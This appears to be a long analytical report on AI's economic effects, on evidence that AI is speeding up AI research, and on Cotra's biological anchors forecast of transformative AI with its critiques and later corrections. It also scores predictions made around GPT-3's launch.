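Economists disagree about where AI is now on the productivity J-curve. Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that by February 2026 Brynjolfsson thought the United States was entering the "harvest phase", because productivity growth had doubled in 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The J-curve is consistent with both a dip and a rise in productivity, so it can't resolve this disagreement unless it specifies when the rise should come. Without a date, someone who believes in the technology can always say that the harvest is still to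 come.

### Use from GPT-3 to late 2026

The table lists measures of use alongside METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. The time horizons come from Understanding AI, and the figures for GPT-3 and ChatGPT come from OpenAI.

| Date | Model | Length of software task | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | GPT-3 | – | Over 300 applications, producing 4.5 billion words a day |
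| November 2022 | GPT-3.5, in the first ChatGPT | 30 seconds | 1 million users in five days |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 100 million weekly ChatGPT users by November |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | 300 million weekly users |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours | 700 million weekly users |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 67% of French firms with 20 or more employees |
| August 2026 | – | – | Nearly half of US workers, at work |

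The last figure comes from GPA's *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment* (2026), a news summary. The measures in the table are not comparable, but the order of events is clear enough. In its first ten months, GPT-3 was mainly a tool for developers. Mass use began with ChatGPT, for which OpenAI announced no record parameter count. Anyone who dated the start of widespread use from GPT-3's jump in size would have been two and a half years early.

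People took up chatbots far faster than factories took up electric motors, partly because they already had computers and internet connections. Firms have been slower, and user counts are a poor measure of how much work AI does. The French survey's 67% includes firms that are only experimenting. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, found that adoption was growing rapidly among American consumers and firms, but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

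### Investment, output and productivity

So far the clearest effect on the economy comes from building AI, not from using it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the combined capital spending of five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than their combined operating cash flow for the first time. He projects that building data centres will take an average of 3.6% of American GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than canals, railways, electrification or telecommunications took during their booms.

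In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's large economic model to estimate how this spending has affected the American economy. He compares the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026 such spending was above trend by 1.3% of GDP, but the extra spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Imports explain most of the difference, since about three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, and buying a foreign chip adds nothing to American output. Adding the stock market boom, which makes households richer and more willing to spend, brings the effect to about 0.6% of GDP and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

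These effects come from demand. A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody uses it. Furman deliberately leaves productivity gains out of his simulation. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In his model, if the boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year.

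The 0.6% built up over a little more than two years, so it added less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. Transformative AI, as this report defines it, would mean growth of 20 to 30% a year. The buildout is a historic investment, but it is a bet on future effects and does not show that they have occurred. The costs have also come before the benefits, which is consistent with the J-curve. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the New York Federal Reserve, reports that demand from AI has raised the price of memory chips and that buyers of consumer electronics are now paying more as a result.

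### Young workers

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the effect might appear in employment before productivity. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP payroll records to track millions of American workers. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs, but among the youngest workers they found a growing gap between the occupations most exposed to AI and the others. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

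Employers mostly cut hiring instead of dismissing people, and employment declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where AI mainly assists workers, employment is flat or rising. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and when they account for higher interest rates and remote work.

They do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than the ADP sample. Estimates that adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

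French evidence is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) finds that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations whose tasks generative AI can most easily perform or assist. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. Because turnover is lower, the number of employees alone may not show the fall in hiring.

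This may already be a serious change for a young graduate looking for office work, but it is still small for the whole economy. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that researchers cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because firms still make only modest use of AI and too little time has passed.

### Mathematics, software and ordinary office work

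Some fields have changed much more. In mathematics, Carollo and colleagues point to the 2026 resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solving this and six other problems. In software, METR estimated that by October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

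Both fields suit AI unusually well because computers can check much of the work. Neither has to wait for factories to be rebuilt, and a new theorem doesn't need a regulator's approval. Progress in these fields is real, but it is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or building firms will change.

In Epoch AI's tests, how well models perform depends heavily on the kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on a new round with six models. None met the standard for employees on any task, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index. Those two score about the same on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra only 65%, so a high index score does not guarantee useful office work.

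The same tests also suggest that the gap may not last. The best score a few weeks earlier was 65%, so if the two rounds are comparable, the best models closed about half of the remaining distance in one release. Epoch AI had also removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues expect economic effects to grow as models cross the threshold on one task after another. If they are right, models can improve for years with little effect on a job before the last few points of improvement have a large effect.

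### The case for slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will affect the world much as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between inventing better methods, building useful applications and getting people to adopt them. A laboratory can speed up the first, but the other two depend on habits, organisations and safety rules, which do not change faster when models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

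Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, put a number on the modest view in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it, using a simple formula:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested savings of about 27% on labour costs, or 14.4% on total costs, since labour is a little over half of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the whole decade.

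His inputs look low now. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the savings came from experiments with models from 2023 or earlier. But even if firms automated every exposed task and saved twice as much on each, the gain would be only 5.7% over ten years, or less than 0.6% a year. The formula gives anything close to transformative growth only if AI takes over most of the economy's tasks at very large savings.

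The formula's omissions matter more. Acemoglu considered only existing tasks and left out the possibility that AI would transform science, which he thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. The mathematical results of 2026 make that omission harder to defend, although a theorem by itself adds little to economic output.

The Washington technology policy institute ITIF (2025) also expects AI's effects over the next decade to be useful but not revolutionary. American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6% a year since. If AI restored the earlier rate for ten years, output per hour would be about 7% higher than if the current rate continued. Most economists would call that a great success, but it would be much smaller than another industrial revolution.

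### AI that speeds up AI research

The opposing argument is that AI could speed up AI research, the one industry where AI companies control adoption themselves. Better models would make research faster, which would lead to better models still. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress into months. Earlier technologies such as electric motors would then be a poor guide, because they did not do the research that improved them.

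The best evidence on this comes from METR's study of Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

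The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the case that AI is the cause. Models also do best on well-defined tasks, so a doubling there need not mean a doubling in the ability to do Epoch AI's office work.

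Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling of the pace of progress would imply. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. In her simple model, progress comes from more training compute and better methods. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace grows only with the square root of labour, so tripling it with no extra compute requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for other assumptions, she gets a range of four to nine times as much. She raises her estimate to about ten times, since faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

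Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports deserve caution, because in a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much time the tools save them.

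Davidson considers whether the loop could sustain itself and produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until AI far surpasses people. He divides the loop into three stages. First, more capable models supply more research labour, and he finds the evidence for this much stronger than he expected. Second, more labour has to increase the total research effort, even though experiments also need compute. He has changed his mind only slightly about this stage. A doubling in pace counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute, but compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Third, more effort has to produce better models, and he finds the evidence for this a little stronger than before. He concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

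Even a strong feedback loop would not automatically shorten delays outside the laboratory, such as the time needed to build a power station or get a regulator's decision. Better models might, however, help firms reorganise faster. Firms now have to redesign work around AI's weaknesses, but a system that could do everything a remote employee does would fit into the existing organisation and could also help redesign it. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI will remain a tool that people must learn to use or become a worker that firms can hire. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to remain a tool for a long time.

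### What each side expects by when

The research-acceleration view can be checked by the end of 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-complete automation is plausible by the end of that year. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes that the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year of her November 2026 post. If people still direct most of Anthropic's research at the end of 2027 and its models are improving no faster than in 2026, the compounding has not happened on that schedule.

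Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by less than 1% by about 2034. ITIF's forecast runs to about 2035. On the normal-technology view, American productivity growth should still be within its historical range at the end of 2027. Most offices should be using AI for more of their work by then, but AI should be running few of them.

Both sides could be right in 2027, because Anthropic might automate its research while national productivity grows by an ordinary 2%. One year of economic data therefore will not refute the case for acceleration. The two views differ more sharply about later years. If automated research shortens the usual delays, growth should rise clearly above its historical range within a few years of the automation, perhaps by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that this would take decades even with automated research.

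Ordinary firms will provide an earlier check. Genre and Parpais report that firms in the French survey expect larger productivity gains and moderate job losses within three years. By early 2029, a repeat of the survey could show whether the share of AI users reporting gains has risen far above 31%.

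## Forecasting transformative AI from computing power: the biological anchors model

The most detailed attempt to forecast the date of transformative AI from scale is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy while she worked there. The report, which appeared in the same year as GPT-3, estimates that an AI project could afford the computing needed to train a transformative model by around 2050.

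Scaling laws alone cannot give a date for transformative AI, because nobody knows what loss a transformative model would need. Cotra instead used the human brain as a reference point, since it is the one existing system with the right abilities. She assumed that a neural network with about the brain's computing power could learn to do transformative work with enough training. This assumption replaces the first two links in the argument from model size.

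She first estimates how many operations the training would take with 2020 methods. She then estimates when a developer could afford the training, as hardware gets cheaper, budgets grow and methods improve.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's central estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. She assumes the AI model will need ten times as many, because human designs are probably less efficient than brains. Models can run faster or slower than people, so she counts in subjective seconds. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, such as the three or four words a person reads in that time.

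Cotra derived the number of parameters from the number of operations per second. In common kinds of network, each parameter is used in 1 to 100 operations per run, and she thought 0.1 to 10 runs a second would match human speech and reactions. A model performing 10¹⁶ operations a second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She settled on about 3 × 10¹⁴, or 300 trillion, which is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. In his plain-language summary of the report, Karnofsky describes GPT-3 as a little smaller than a mouse brain.

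The training compute is then:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be months for learning to run a long research project. D is the number of data points, each H seconds long. Cotra assumed that D grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, relying heavily on Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws.

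In one of Cotra's scenarios, H has a median of 32 subjective seconds. A reader's comment on her follow-up post, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), gives the median for D as 22 trillion. The product is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ operations. Cotra, who worked with whole probability distributions, got a median of about 10³¹, which is some 30 million times the number of operations used to train GPT-3.

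### The six anchors

Cotra did not know which comparison with biology was the right one, so she used six and gave each a probability:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a child growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
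| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low. In that case Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

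For the lifetime anchor, she assumed a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That makes 10²⁴ operations, about three times what it took to train GPT-3. She raised this a thousandfold, mainly because neural networks need far more data than people do. GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. She then removed most of the probability on amounts of computing that developers could already afford, because a company would probably have built something hugely profitable by then if that little computing were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

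The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²¹ creatures alive at any time, each performing about 10,000 operations a second, as a nematode worm does. For the genome anchor, she gave the model only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome, but assumed that each data point lasts for years. She doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact network.

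### From operations to a year

In the second half of the framework, three trends make the required training affordable:

- **Hardware prices.** The price of an operation halves about every 2.5 years.
- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years.

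The ceiling on spending is high. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year and the Apollo programme at about 0.8%.

The short-horizon anchor shows how these trends lead to a date. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. With the price halving twice by 2025, a dollar then buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. If methods also become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, those operations can do as much as 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations could with 2020 methods. This adjusted quantity is called effective compute.

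The anchor requires 10³¹ operations, about 6,000 times as many, which is 12.6 doublings. Rising spending adds half a doubling a year, and lower prices and better methods add 0.4 each, for a total of 1.3 a year. The training therefore becomes affordable 9.7 years after 2025, or around 2035. A similar calculation for the medium-horizon anchor gives about 2045, a few years after spending reaches its ceiling.

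Cotra combined all the anchors in this way, allowing for uncertainty in each. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) puts the resulting probabilities at about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 45% in the aggressive one, and 18% as a best guess. The same framework could therefore support very different plans. When Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she called her estimates "very much in flux".

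### Cotra's revision and its successors

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She made the change mainly because she had decided that a less capable model would be enough. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, because the faster progress that followed would soon produce the other abilities. Little of the change came from new measurements of the brain or of computing.

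The lower bar also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had given weight to long horizons because she thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do, and that training this ability might require data points lasting months. A model can write code for AI research without this ability. She also noted that deep learning had not stalled, that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, and that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as many operations in 2020 as she had assumed. Newer chips were 2 to 3 times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid less than the rental prices she had used, and developers were getting more computation out of each chip.

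Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on Chinchilla pointed to a later date instead. It implied that data should grow in proportion to parameters, not to their 0.8th power. At 20 data points per parameter, a network with 300 trillion parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, about 270 times the 22 trillion in the earlier calculation. At the pace Cotra assumed, that would delay the short-horizon anchor by about six years.

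Some readers found this perverse, since Chinchilla had shown developers how to get a better model from the same compute. It happens because Cotra fixes the model's size in advance. If transformative AI requires a network as large as the brain, the finding that large networks need more text raises the estimate of the compute required. But if the requirement is a certain loss, Chinchilla lowers the estimate, because a smaller network can reach that loss. The brain comparison therefore assumes something about size that the evidence on language models does not favour.

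Tom Davidson extended the framework in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. By November 2026, Cotra was extrapolating directly from the pace of research at Anthropic, without reference to brains.

### Are brains any guide?

Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The method had a poor record. The roboticist Hans Moravec, one of its pioneers, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

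Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses reveals nothing about how much the other needs. He also objected that AI advances through unpredictable changes of approach, which a steady rate of algorithmic progress cannot represent. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki entry on the dispute, quotes his test of the steady-rate assumption. Cotra's figures apparently implied that methods had become about 50 times as efficient since the years before deep learning. If so, the old methods with 50 times the compute should be able to match anything deep learning could do in 2021, which Yudkowsky plainly thought they couldn't.

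Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support him, because they show that the transformer's advantage depends on the size of the training run. This is a problem for any calculation that multiplies compute by a single efficiency figure, although it can still work as an approximation over a few years.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. He said she had estimated when one route to transformative AI would become affordable, without claiming that developers would take that route or that the date was her whole view. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but defended the method as a way to set bounds. He argued that if brute-force training would become affordable this century, a cleverer method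 might produce transformative AI sooner.

This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it changes what the 2050 median means. As an upper bound, 2050 is compatible with transformative AI in 2030, which would be unlikely if 2050 were a best guess. Yudkowsky also worried that a long, careful report would lend authority to its central number, however many caveats came with it.

He expected AGI earlier, arguing that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) mentions a not entirely serious bet on 2030 at even odds.

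### Thirteen orders of magnitude

The medians of the six anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹. That range would be too wide to be useful for most purposes, but it matters less for forecasting a date because effective compute grows exponentially. In the calculation above, effective compute doubles 1.3 times a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by about two and a half years. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the same error shifts the date by only one year.

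Alexander looked back at the framework in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He found that the most extreme anchors roughly cancel each other out, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. He couldn't tell whether this was good design or luck.

Cotra considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. Alexander thinks the evidence has since ruled out the shortest version, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed the world. But METR's time horizon measures what finished models can do, while Cotra's horizon length describes how they are trained. If a model learns mostly by predicting single tokens and can then work for hours, that is, if anything, evidence that training on short horizons can produce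 the ability to do long tasks. The question remains open because models also learn through reinforcement learning on long tasks, which may explain some of that ability.

### Enough compute is not a working system

Even if the computing requirement and the trends are right, the framework gives only the year in which a training run becomes affordable. According to Karnofsky's summary, a developer would also need researchers, experiments and, above all, a way to give the model a huge number of attempts at the key task. Someone could buy 10³⁴ operations without knowing how to set up ten trillion useful exercises in scientific research. Cotra also left out events such as wars or strict regulation.

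An exercise with other forecasters shows how much these gaps can matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, put their predictions for hardware, spending and methods into Cotra's framework. The median date for transformative AI moved to about 2090, mostly because the superforecasters expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, the framework gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, although the superforecasters put the chance at less than 4% when asked directly.

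The superforecasters had defined transformative AI as growth that takes the world economy more than 15% above its previous peak in a year. They gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, which also counted cheap systems that fully replace human labour. So they doubted both that such systems would be built, even with enough compute, and that the systems would make the economy grow that fast. Cotra's framework covers neither of these doubts. However, the superforecasters' answers were not fully consistent, and their inputs proved inaccurate. They expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, but by Epoch AI's estimates, a training run had already cost more than that in 2023.

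### The inputs against events

Alexander compares Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with a 2025 review by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 along with projections of what companies planned to do next. The table combines his findings with Cotra's corrections and the disclosures described in earlier sections:

| Input | Assumption in 2020 | Evidence by 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
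| Operations per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ | Nearly ten times as many | Too low |
| Fall in hardware prices | Halving every 2.5 years | Close to the forecast | Small |
| Most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion | Known runs cost much less | Probably too high |
| Growth in spending | Rapid, then doubling every two years | Close to the forecast | Small |
| Length of training runs | No growth | Runs became longer | Too low |
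| Algorithmic progress | About 30% a year | Up to about 200% a year | Much too low |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year, by Crox's figures | Too low |

The forecast's largest error came from its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that classify images, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to between 2 and 3.5 years because she expected slower progress on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could aim at directly. Alexander argues that she should have expected faster progress instead, because researchers had already made the easy improvements to image classification, while language models had far more room to improve. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other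 major one.

The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed the weakness early, mentioning in passing that the algorithmic estimate came from one paper on image classifiers. His main objection, which Alexander considers mistaken, was that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that hardware would keep improving. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later objected that Cotra had used single fixed values for such trends instead of ranges. Ranges would have widened the forecast and given more probability to early dates.

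The effect of this one input is easy to calculate. Here are the two worked examples again, with everything else as Cotra assumed in 2020:

| Efficiency gain per year | Short horizon affordable | Medium horizon affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (halving every 2.5 years) | 2035 | about 2045 |
| 90% (halving every 13 months) | 2030 | 2037 |
| 200% (halving every 7.6 months) | 2028 | 2032 |

The middle row uses the rate from Patel and Han's small experiments, and the last row uses Epoch AI's. Even the slower rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by eight years. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version of the framework, the median date fell to 2030.

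The figure of 10.7 may be too high. It multiplies a 3.6-fold annual growth in training compute by a threefold gain in efficiency. At 3.6 times a year, training runs would have grown from GPT-3's size in May 2020 to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations by October 2026, but most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶. Growth from GPT-3 to that limit is about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, and with the range of efficiency estimates given earlier, effective compute would have grown 5 to 7 times a year. Other companies may have trained larger models, and this calculation leaves out post-training. Cotra's figure still looks too low, but perhaps by a factor of less than two a year instead of three.

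Her forecast of the compute itself may even have been too high. With her corrected hardware prices, a $1 billion run in 2025 would have used nearly 4 × 10²⁷ operations, about 40 times the limit that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. A fortyfold shortfall matters less than an error in a growth rate, because it is a single delay of about five doublings, or two years at the fastest pace in the table, while an error in a growth rate gets larger every year.

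The anchors are harder to check. Many models have passed the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime, and GPT-4 used about 20 times as many, so the unadjusted figure was clearly not enough for transformative AI. After adjusting for efficiency gains since 2020, MAI-Base-2's training compute is equivalent to between 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods, which is close to the median for the lifetime anchor. This anchor now looks less likely because economic statistics don't show anything close to transformative growth, although growth would lag behind the training run. The short-horizon anchor is still at least 500 times larger than MAI-Base-2's adjusted compute.

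Alexander concludes that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that correcting one or two inputs would have made the forecast look prescient. He has data on the inputs, but he judges Cotra's date by comparing it with what informed people expected in early 2026, which ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s and could also be wrong. Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody yet knows how far off 2050 was.

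### The same forecast from one parameter count

Someone with only the GPT-3 announcement could have made a much simpler forecast. OpenAI's models had grown 117-fold in fifteen months. At that pace, the further 1,700-fold growth needed to reach Cotra's 300 trillion parameters would take about two years, so a brain-sized model would have appeared around May 2022. More than four years after that date, MAI-Base-2 had 2.8 trillion parameters, less than a hundredth of Cotra's figure.

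Cotra's framework shows why the simple forecast failed. Even with short horizons, training such a model would take 10³¹ operations. At her 2020 price of 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced in a year. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars, which a company could raise at once. Further jumps of that kind had to wait for cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better methods, which a parameter count does not measure.

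Cotra used GPT-3 as one more observation of how networks behave as they grow, and as a starting point for measuring the distance to a brain-sized model. It was a reason to adjust a few inputs. When she moved her median to 2040 two years later, she could list what had changed and roughly how much each change mattered, and critics could identify algorithmic progress as the weakest input.

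## How predictions made around GPT-3's launch turned out

Cotra's forecast came with explicit inputs, so critics could later say which of them was wrong. Most people who commented on GPT-3 around its launch gave no inputs, and almost none of their claims included the date, measure and threshold that a checkable prediction needs. The scores below therefore use a looser test. A claim counts as a hit or a miss if events by December 2026 could clearly have proved it wrong. Claims about a later period are too early to score, and other claims that events could not clearly have disproved are too vague.

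### Guesses from March 2019

On 21 March 2019, five weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-2, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss the future of AI, guessed that GPT-3 would appear in 2020, have between 100 billion and a trillion parameters, and learn from about 400 gigabytes of text. GPT-3 came out in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI had filtered its web text down to 570 gigabytes. The size guess was bold at the time, since even the low end of the range was 67 times the size of GPT-2.

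When GPT-3 appeared, the same user graded their earlier guesses, some of which were wrong. The user had expected the model to learn from pictures as well as text, and to convert each into the other at about 70% of human performance, but GPT-3 handles only text. The user had also thought the public wouldn't hear of the model until 2021.

Another forum member replied that the guess about pictures depended too much on how OpenAI would organise its research, since the company was working on images in a parallel project. In January 2021 OpenAI released DALL-E, a version of GPT-3 that generates images from descriptions. A prediction of such a system by early 2021 would have been right if it hadn't specified the model. The size guess was correct, but it didn't help with the guess about abilities.

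### Hopes in the summer of 2020

The most influential hopeful essay was *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer. Branwen admits he was wrong before GPT-3, when he expected a model of about 100 billion parameters and thought the benefits of scale were already starting to shrink. GPT-3 changed his mind, and he argued that scaling to trillions of parameters would be both possible and useful, with thousands of chips and a budget of perhaps $10 million to $100 million.

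Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 both have more than 2 trillion parameters, so this prediction came true, but the parameter counts overstate the match because Branwen was extrapolating from dense models and these two are mixtures of experts. He also expected developers to go 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3, but didn't say when. MAI-Base-2 used about 75 times as much training compute as GPT-3, which is close to the lower end of that range.

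His forecast for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, is harder to judge. He thought, "eyeballing the graphs", that it and many other benchmarks would "fall" by 10 trillion parameters, but he gave no date and no score that would count as falling. Developers also stopped growing their models in the way the graphs assumed, so a high WinoGrande score from a smaller, better-trained model would be little evidence for or against his extrapolation.

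Branwen's clearest miss was about other people. He thought it "unlikely that many entities will modify their research philosophies", let alone start an arms race. Within two years, at least three developers had trained dense models larger than GPT-3, and by 2025 capital spending at five large technology companies had roughly quadrupled. Someone who was mostly right about scale badly underestimated how many companies would agree with him. (Branwen has kept revising the essay, so its present wording may differ in places from that of 2020.)

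Other forecasters were more accurate about spending. Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020) carried an argument that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and a similar amount on capital investment. The argument concluded that spending $1 billion or more to scale GPT up another hundredfold was "entirely plausible right now" if executives began to see language models as a source of profit. Less than three years later, GPT-4 used about 65 times as much training compute as GPT-3. But the argument was only that such spending was plausible, so it would have looked just as sound if no company had spent the money.

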